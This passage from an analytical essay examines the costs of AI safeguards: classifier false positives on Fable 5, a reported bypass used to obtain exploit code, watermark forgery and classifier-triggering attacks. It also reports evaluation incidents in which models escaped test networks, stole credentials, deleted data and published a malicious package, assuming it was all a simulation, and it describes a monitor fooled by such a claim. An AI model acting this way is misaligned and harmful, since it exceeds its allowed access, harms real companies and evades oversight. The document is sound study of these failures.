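| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards, not the test setup. The overall block rate of 36% means little because the tester chose subjects close to the classifiers' targets. The rates for individual subjects are rough because each had only 15 questions, but a subject with all 15 blocked is unlikely to have a true rate much below 80%. The results fit Anthropic's statement that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back for the time being.

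*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards also kept several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled file, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%. Outsiders therefore had less evidence than usual about a new and powerful model.

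### Hidden limits and a reported bypass

Fable 5 had another safeguard, hidden from users, that limited the model's help with frontier AI research (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic reversed the policy after a backlash that began within hours of the launch. In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and have very few false positives. Anthropic called the decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". According to Fortune, the company also warned that the visible version would wrongly flag more requests.

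Telling users when a safeguard has acted changes C_fp, the harm from each wrong block, as well as the number of wrong blocks. A researcher who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may trust it or blame her own work. If she sees a notice, she can rephrase the request, use another model or complain. A safeguard that notifies users can therefore do less total harm than a hidden one, even if it has more false positives.

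On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

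Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that the bypass gave no access to dangerous abilities. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

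If Anthropic's account is right, the extra harm from this bypass was close to zero, and the threshold rule would not justify a block that interrupts ordinary programmers. The new classifier may still have been worthwhile, since the government lifted the controls on 30 June and most users would probably accept some interrupted debugging to get the model back. But in that case, the classifier's main benefit was satisfying a regulator rather than preventing attacks.

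### Narrower classifiers, August and September

Two months after the launch, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's testing. Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

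Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Programmers using it in Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The drop came partly from a policy change that allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic still blocked penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled programs for flaws.

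Neither percentage gives the share of harmless requests that the classifiers still block. An 85% cut would leave 3% of medical questions wrongly blocked if the launch version wrongly blocked 20%, but 0.6% if it wrongly blocked 4%.

A classifier that wrongly blocks less and misses no more would be a risk-superior option in Wiener's sense. For cybersecurity there is some evidence of this, since Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own test. For biology the company said only that the new classifier would "generally" still trigger on harmful and dual-use research, and gave no miss rates from before and after the change. (Dual-use work can serve both helpful and harmful ends.)

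Anthropic began charging for some blocked requests. If the biology classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, a customer who pays by use still pays for it. The charge is meant to make probing the safeguards expensive for attackers. Anthropic applies it only in the categories where it says false positives are rarest, but a customer whose harmless biology question is blocked now pays a small amount without getting an answer.

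### The case for accepting wrong blocks

Anthropic deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. One reason for the margin is that missing a dangerous request could do great harm, so the classifier blocks requests even when the chance of danger is low. The other is that many attempts to get around a classifier succeed only slightly, so with a wide margin, even a successful attacker may get only a harmless answer.

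In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Failing to rule out a harm is weak evidence that it will happen, but it can justify a safeguard when the possible harm is enormous, because nobody can wait for a few disasters and then adjust the threshold. OpenAI makes this argument, saying that it is not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong safeguards should be.

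Anthropic argues that it could release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier by starting with a crude, broad classifier and improving it afterwards. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the decision by pointing out that the realistic alternative was Opus 4.8, so someone who gets Opus in 5% of sessions is better off than someone who gets it in all of them.

This is a good argument for releasing the model with imperfect safeguards, even for biologists, who could keep using Opus as before. It doesn't show that the safeguards were as narrow as they could have been. Anthropic removed 85% of the biology fallbacks within two months, so more work could have prevented much of the early blocking, though perhaps not by June.

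### Who bears the loss

Working biologists lose the most, because the classifiers cover the subjects they work on. In August 2026 Anthropic offered scientists discounted plans and research credits, but biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models. Blocking them may do much more than inconvenience them. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design by about ten times, and patients would also lose out if researchers could not use such abilities.

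Security defenders face a similar problem, since finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Fable 5.1 blocks far less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5. paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that people responding to a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found that guardrails could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Wrongly blocking a defender does more harm during an incident, because the attacker may still be inside the system.

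Cybersecurity safeguards can also hinder people in other fields. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks such as physics simulation and formal proofs. As paddo notes, the tasks are not about cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards intervened. The gap is only about twice its statistical error, so its exact size is uncertain.

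It is unclear how many users leave for models with weaker safeguards. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one person's account, and his business benefits when customers use several models. Harmless users who switch to an equally good model recover most of what they lost to the block, but the block prevents little harm if attackers can switch too.

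### Removing knowledge during training

Some of the alternatives are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An outside classifier offers little protection for these models because the person running one can leave the classifier out. A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training.

Removing cyberattack material from a model's training data may only slow its progress at hacking. In a hypothetical example, a developer's last model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its next one would score 90% without the removal. If removing the material lowers that score to 80%, the new model loses only 10 of the 60 points it would have gained and is still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

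Removing hazardous knowledge from a model makes it worse for attackers and defenders alike. This safeguard has no false positive rate because it never blocks a particular request. It can also remove knowledge of related subjects. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues used a method called RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from already trained models. The models kept most of their general ability but also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. A developer can switch off a classifier for a trusted hospital, but would have to supply a different model to give the hospital the missing knowledge.

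### Special access for vetted users

Developers' next fix is to relax the classifiers for people they have vetted. The threshold rule supports this. Suppose the threshold is 0.01%. If one in 2,000 members of the public who ask a certain virology question intends harm (0.05%), the system should block the question. If only one in 200,000 vetted virologists who ask it intends harm (0.0005%), the system should allow it. A wrong block may also be 100 times as bad for a virologist as for a curious member of the public, which would raise the threshold for her to about 1%.

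In 2025 Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers, and offers selected institutions a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Anthropic's newer Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research, while the model's other safeguards stay on.

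These programmes started small. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. By 1 September it had enrolled its first participants and expected to open enrolment more widely soon, but only a set of US organisations had direct access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program did not yet include Mythos models.

Vetting favours people with institutional backing. A university laboratory can document its biosafety controls, while an independent security researcher, a small company or a scientist in a country without an approved partner may be just as honest but have much less evidence to offer. Applicants also give up some privacy, as with the identity checks in the previous section. An exempted account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one, which is a good reason to examine an applicant's information security as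 well as her intentions.

A company can also share some of a model's abilities without giving people direct access to it. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Claude Security is available to every customer on the company's enterprise plan. Customers get help with defence but cannot ask the model to write an exploit. This works for a well-defined task like scanning code, but a biologist exploring a new idea needs to ask questions that no product designer has anticipated.

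## Safeguards that can be attacked or can fail on their own

Besides making ordinary mistakes, such as flagging a plain writer's essay or blocking a biologist, safeguards can do harm because they are software that people install, trust and keep running. Antivirus software needs deep access to a computer to catch malicious programs, so a fault in it can stop the whole machine. A university may act on a watermark detector's result, so anyone who can fool the detector can choose who gets the blame. Thieves can also target the records a safeguard keeps, as they did with the identity documents that Discord's contractor held for age appeals.

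A false positive rate is a poor guide to this kind of harm, because testers usually measure it on cases that nobody has tampered with. An attacker looks for the rare inputs that make the safeguard fail, then produces as many as he needs.

### Forged watermarks

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark the text their models write. Anthropic began marking Claude's output worldwide in August 2026 after signing a European Union code on labelling AI content, according to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026).

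In the best-studied design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists before the model picks each word, and the model slightly favours the "green" list. Whoever holds the key can then count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, a person's text of T words should contain about T/2 of them. For a text with g green words, the detector computes

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

and flags the text if z is high enough. A 200-word text with 130 green words has a z of about 4.2. Chance alone would give a person's text such a score less than once in 50,000 times, so a match looks close to conclusive.

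That calculation assumes that nobody is trying to match the key. A forger studies watermarked text to learn which words the model favours, then uses them in his own text. Suppose a detector checks 100,000 human texts, 100 of which carry a forged watermark, and it accepts 90% of the forgeries (invented figures). It will accept about 90 forgeries and flag at most two of the other texts by chance. The forger also chooses his target, so he could attribute a dangerous text to a company's model or mark a genuine statement so that readers dismiss it as AI-written.

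Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, tested nine watermarks against forgery and edits meant to erase them. They set every detector to accept 5% of unmarked texts as watermarked, so a forgery rate near 5% means the forger learned almost nothing.

| What the key depends on | Watermarks | Forgeries accepted | Signal lost to the worst edit |
|---|---|---|---|
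| The last few words | SynthID, DiPmark, KGW-4 | 5–9% | 66–93% |
| Nothing, the previous word, or the meaning of the text so far | Unigram, KGW-1, SIR | 87–100% | 15–41% |
| The meaning of each sentence | SemStamp, k-SemStamp | 96–99% | 100% |
| The grammar of the previous sentence | KeyedLex | 33–56% | 53–60% |

If a text watermark's key depends on the last few words, it almost never repeats, so a forger can't learn it. But changing one word also changes the key for the words after it, so paraphrasing removes most of the signal. With a fixed key, the watermark survives paraphrasing, but a forger has plenty of examples to learn from.

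Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all use the first type, though Carmona and colleagues could test only Google's SynthID because the other two companies' versions are not public. When used to accuse individuals, this type fails in the less harmful way, because it will often miss a student who paraphrases AI text, but an enemy can't easily use it to frame a student.

The researchers designed KeyedLex themselves, and it ranks best because they score each watermark by its worse result on two measures, the share of the signal lost and the share of forgeries accepted. This treats losing 60% of the signal as equal to accepting 60% of forgeries. If a forged mark can lead to someone losing a degree, SynthID's forgery acceptance rate of 6–9% is much better than KeyedLex's 33–56%.

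A high acceptance rate can overstate the danger, because some forged texts read badly. In tests reported in *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), detectors accepted 98–100% of one method's forgeries, but only 47–64% also met a quality standard. However, forgery now takes less training data. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reports a 62% success rate against one watermark after training on only 100 pairs of texts, compared with 6% for an earlier method that used 10,000 examples.

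To make watermarks harder to forge, a provider can hold several keys and pick one at random for each text, so that a forger who pools many texts learns a mix of patterns rather than any single one. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) found that this lowered forgery rates for every watermark tested. In one test of another design, *StealthInk* (2025), detectors still accepted 29% of forgeries, about three times the false positive rate of just under 10%.

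Someone can also add a harmful sentence to watermarked text that a model wrote, without forging the watermark. This works better when the watermark is more resistant to editing. *DualGuard* (2025) adds a second hidden signal meant to reveal such insertions and trace where they came from.

A watermark sometimes misleads people even when no one has attacked it. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out that Claude's watermark also marks text the model has only proofread, which EU law exempts from marking. A student who had Claude check the spelling in her own essay could therefore hand in a watermarked one. The watermark would be genuine, but a teacher who took it as proof that Claude wrote the essay would be wrong.

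### Filters that an attacker sets off

An attacker can make a safety classifier block somebody else's harmless requests. Most research on attacks against these classifiers is instead about getting harmful requests past them. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied an attacker who could secretly insert a short piece of text into a victim's requests. About 30 innocent-looking characters were enough to make Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, block more than 97% of requests.

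The attacker in this experiment had already tampered with the victim's software, and could study the classifier's internal workings because Meta had published it. The 97% figure therefore doesn't apply to a closed commercial system. Still, the victim would see only ordinary refusals and might blame the AI company.

When a classifier also checks files and search results, as Anthropic's do, a stranger's document can in principle set it off, so an attacker may not need to tamper with the classifier itself. This would matter most during a break-in, when defenders may need a model to read material that the attacker wrote.

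A wide safety margin makes the problem worse, because more harmless text lies close to the threshold. Falling back to a weaker model limits the damage. Judging outside documents separately would also help, because the system could set aside one suspicious file and carry on with the rest of the task. Occasional sabotage of this kind is probably acceptable for a filter that keeps a chatbot from helping with a biological weapon, but it is harder to justify for one that blocks swearing.

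### Safety tests that reached real companies

AI companies test how well a new model can hack before they release it, so they know which safeguards it needs. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a secret on a machine in a closed network and tells the model to break in and find it. The company switches off the usual cybersecurity classifiers because they would hide what the model can do, so people outside the exercise rely on the closed network for protection.

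On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of such a network through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed three break-ins on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it disclosed a fourth that its first search had missed. All four happened in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude's prompts described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

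The earliest break-in happened in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In another exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company online, stole credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise.

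Claude Mythos 5 put great effort into publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a scanner that a security company used to check new packages for malware. The scanner had to run unknown code to do its job, and running this package gave the model credentials for the company's systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

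In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued.

Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide their actions or pursued goals beyond the exercise. But the two affected companies it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions on their own.

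#### Anthropic's change of mind

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend). It revised this view in September, when it thought the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued the task recklessly.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown the same computer output without the earlier steps, they were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system.

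In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but always after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so they may do so less often on the real internet.

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argued in July that the cases were mainly about containment (*When AI doesn't know the target is real*). He was right that a sealed network would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. But in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. When a test requires internet access, its safety depends much more on how the model behaves.

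Other developers had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. A problem at four developers is unlikely to be caused by one careless contractor.

#### What changed, and whether the tests were worth it

Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity tests and briefly paused its internal ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers must now use isolated environments, with no internet access by default, and check the configuration before every evaluation. They must also confirm that the task can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere. Prompts must state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment,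 which may be false.

Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's September tests, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

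The three incidents disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but companies run these exercises many thousands of times. Still, a company that skipped the tests would have to guess which safeguards a model needed before releasing it to millions of people. Anthropic found that the classifiers it later shipped with Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. The tests were therefore probably worth running, but that doesn't excuse the damage, because running them on a properly closed network would have given nearly the same information. That option would have been fairly cheap and, in Wiener's terms, risk-superior.

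### Updates that break what they protect

The best-known failure of a protective update happened before AI played much part in finding software flaws. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells software that watches computers for signs of attack, sent out a small update to help detect a new kind. The update referred to 21 pieces of data, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it shouldn't have and crashed. Because it ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed with it.

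Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing on restart before they could receive the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. Customers could already delay new versions of the main program, but this kind of update went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages. A delay of a few hours would have reduced customers' protection only slightly, so most of the harm was avoidable.

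#### The NSA outage

In 2026 AI tools helped reveal two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. The flaws let attackers take full control of a server. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reported that when the fix came out on 21 October, nearly 70% of websites needed it and attackers were already exploiting the flaws. The US National Security Agency urged people to take unpatched systems offline, according to *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (Rijo, 2026).

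On 17 November the NSA's internal network for classified communication failed. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). The NSA said only that the network went down "during scheduled routine maintenance", which is compatible with his account. A source told Matishak that Clayton was right (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). The agency closed its campus to most employees that evening and staggered their arrival the next day, though the source said that classified work continued unimpeded. By 20 November the network appeared to be working again (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed,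 people familiar say*).

AI was only partly responsible for the discovery. An audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024 (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). PHP's security team repeatedly delayed a fix because each option might break existing websites or create new weaknesses, and nobody yet knew how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. Reviews with AI tools in 2026 made the full danger clear. The team had worried about the countervailing risk but underestimated the target risk, and the delay left the flaw open for about two years.

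Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration also had serious outages that November. Investigators found no common cause, and Clayton told Congress the outages were separate. Microsoft said AI had not caused its own. These outages are therefore not evidence that AI-driven patching is breaking systems in general.

Based on what is publicly known, a few days of staggered arrivals at the NSA is a small disruption to accept for closing a flaw that could give an attacker control of a server. *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages* (Francis, 2026) reports that Clayton expects more "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service". If AI keeps finding flaws faster, administrators will have to install more patches with less time to test each one.

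#### How fast to release a fix

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from a bad one, but it leaves the remaining machines exposed for longer. Suppose a company protects a million computers, and one update in 1,000 crashes every machine that installs it (invented figures). Releasing each update to everyone at once causes an average of 1,000 crashes per update. If the company first tries each update on 1% of the machines for a day and catches any fault there, the average falls to 10.

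Meanwhile, 990,000 machines go a day without protection. If attackers break into one in 10,000 of them that day, the delay allows 99 break-ins, and staging is worthwhile unless a break-in is more than ten times as bad as a crash. At a rate of one in 100, the delay allows 9,900 break-ins, and the company should release the fix to every machine immediately.

Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs, and Google reported in November that criminals were using language models to do this. A staged release leaves some machines unpatched in the meantime, so it will often be right for a routine update but wrong for a flaw like the one in PHP. For urgent fixes, the best available compromise may be to run the update on a small group of varied machines for a few hours before releasing it to the rest.

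### Privileges and off switches

A safeguard with fewer privileges does less damage when it fails or an attacker takes control of it. After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft began work on letting security products run outside the Windows kernel, where a crash would stop the product but not the computer. From there, however, the product may detect less of what an attacker does in the kernel. For a scanner that has to run suspicious code, isolation is a better remedy. If the security company's scanner had run on a machine with no useful credentials and no way to send data out, the malicious package could not have stolen anything useful.

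An off switch has to work even when the safeguard has crashed, and CrowdStrike's did not. If the computers had automatically removed the latest update after two failed starts, many of them would have recovered without a technician.

Someone also has to decide beforehand what happens while the safeguard is off. If the monitored system keeps running, an attacker who can crash the monitor gets an unguarded target. If the system stops, the attacker can halt its work by crashing the monitor. A hospital should usually keep its computers running if the security software fails, because patients need care in the meantime. A company testing a model's hacking ability should stop the test, since it loses only a few hours of work.

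## What several layers do to misses, false alarms and shared failures

Any single safeguard can fail, so organisations often run several against the same harm, which engineers call defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that independent and overlapping layers may be advisable for general-purpose AI, so that the others still work if one fails. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's value depends mostly on whether it fails on the same cases as the others.

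### Layers that fail independently

Suppose k layers check every case, each with miss rate m and false positive rate f, and their errors are independent. If any one layer can block a case, a harmful case gets through only when all k layers miss it, but a single mistaken layer is enough to block a harmless one:

misses = mᵏ

false alarms = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If the system blocks a case only when every layer flags it, the miss rate becomes 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ and the false alarm rate becomes fᵏ. The table shows the results for three layers, each with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 2%.

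| Rule for blocking a case | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 20% | 2% |
| Any of three layers objects | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| At least two of three object | 10.4% | 0.12% |
| All three object | 48.8% | 0.0008% |

A majority vote produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single layer, so it would be a risk-superior option, in Wiener's terms, if the layers were independent. The other two rules reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

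Each extra layer also helps less than the one before. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 cases are harmful and any layer can block. The first layer catches 800 of them and raises 1,980 false alarms. A second catches 160 more and adds about 1,940 false alarms, and a third catches 32 more and adds about 1,900. The third layer raises about 59 false alarms for each extra catch, compared with 2.5 for the first. By the threshold rule for safety classifiers, the third layer is worth having only if a miss is more than 59 times as bad as a wrong block.

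### A weakness that every layer shares

Now suppose that 5% of harmful cases defeat every layer for the same reason, perhaps because they are in a language that none of the layers handles well. Each layer still misses 20% of harmful cases overall, so it must miss about 15.8% of the other 95%. Together the three layers miss

5% + 95% × 0.158³ ≈ 5.4%,

which is nearly seven times the 0.8% that independence predicts. Adding more layers barely helps. With ten, misses would still be just above 5%, but false alarms would reach 18%. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each would still show a miss rate of 20%.

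For two layers, the effect of shared errors follows from their correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent:

joint misses = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If both layers miss 20% and the correlation ρ between their misses is 0.3, they jointly miss 4% + 0.3 × 16% = 8.8%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study how often two AI models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 models from five families, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, shared errors were slightly higher across families than within them. This happens because the formula's first term depends only on how often each model errs. A more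 accurate second checker may therefore help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the layers fail together. For example, two systems might each have three layers and face the same four equally common kinds of attack. In the first system, three kinds each get past a different pair of layers, and the fourth gets past none. In the second, one kind gets past all three layers, and the others each get past a different single layer. In both systems, every layer misses half the attacks, and the misses of any two layers are uncorrelated. But the first system stops every attack, while the second lets a quarter through.

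### How often AI models fail together

AI safeguards can share weaknesses for several reasons. Developers train models on much of the same text, and a company may build two safeguards on one model or buy both from one vendor. Some cases are also hard for any safeguard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

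Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. That baseline is rather low, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. If this continues, replacing every layer with a better model will reduce each layer's misses but make the remaining ones more likely to coincide.

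Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the 51 may be reasonable disagreements.

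Answers to mathematics problems are harder to dispute. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted that all 67 would fail only 2.3% of the problems, so pairwise correlations again understated how often the models failed together.

A majority vote can also overrule a model that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A safeguard can use a lone correct model by acting whenever any model flags a problem, but then it also acts on every model's false alarms.

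These results all come from test questions, and safeguards might behave differently. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested layers that check what an AI agent is about to do on a computer, such as deleting a database. The test set included 560 actions that the layers should have blocked.

| Layers | Misses of each | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
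| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rules look for patterns in the text of the action and use no language model, which probably explains why they fail on different cases. But Yang could not establish that the errors were fully independent, and the rules missed 53% of a group of actions they did not target. Improving one layer also does not necessarily improve the whole system. Extra rules cut the rule layer's misses by about a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three AI judges had let through.

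Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted to the layers. Such an attacker would look for something that defeats all of them at once, as the humanizer defeated both detectors in the Notre Dame experiment.

False alarms can also coincide. All seven detectors in the 2023 test wrongly flagged some of the same essays by non-native writers, so requiring several detectors to agree may protect honest writers much less than the formula predicts.

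### Sagan's guards

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued more broadly against assuming that more protection is safer. Experts had urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Sagan warned that extra guards could increase the danger.

One reason is that an added component can bring down the whole system, which engineers call a common-mode error. A spare engine keeps an aircraft flying if another stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Likewise, each guard added to a security force might be working for terrorists. If, hypothetically, 1% of recruits were doing so, a force of five would have about a 5% chance of including at least one, and a force of 20 about an 18% chance. Software monitors carry a similar risk when they hold credentials for sensitive systems,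 as the package scanner in the previous section did.

Sagan's other two reasons concern behaviour. Guards may shirk because they expect a colleague to respond. Managers who feel safer may take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation. A company might overcompensate by giving its AI agents wider permissions after installing a second monitor.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Matthew Bunn (2004) agreed that guards affect one another but pointed out that the effect can also be positive. Guards who feel hopelessly outgunned may run away, while a larger force may stand and fight. A larger force can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes it harder for one traitor to cause a catastrophe.

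Bunn also showed how much the conclusion depends on how much guards are assumed to shirk. In the table, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack. Only one guard needs to succeed, so n guards who each succeed with probability e stop the attack with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. The columns differ only in how much each added guard lowers the others' chance of success.

| Number of guards | Each loses 15 percentage points | Each keeps 85% of effectiveness | Each keeps 95% of effectiveness |
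|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The first column shows Sagan's illustration, in which adding a sixth guard makes the whole force useless. Bunn found this implausible because experienced managers around the world employ large guard forces. He proposed measuring the effect in mock attacks, although guards who know they are being tested may shirk less than usual.

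Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2007) turns Sagan's three reasons into a simulation in which managers start with eight guards, need ten, and hire more whenever security seems too low. Without side effects, security reaches the desired level. Common-mode error makes the policy backfire. When the force outgrows the managers' ability to supervise it, infiltrators get in and security falls, which prompts the managers to hire still more guards.

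Shirking alone only increased the number of guards needed, but it worsened the damage from infiltration. Under the simulation's assumptions, 12 guards do the work of about 8, and managers need roughly 17 to get the work of 10. Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire, but it left the system closer to one. Ghaffarzadegan concluded that the simulation supported the first two of Sagan's hypotheses. When managers increased supervision capacity along with the number of guards, security stayed close to the desired level.

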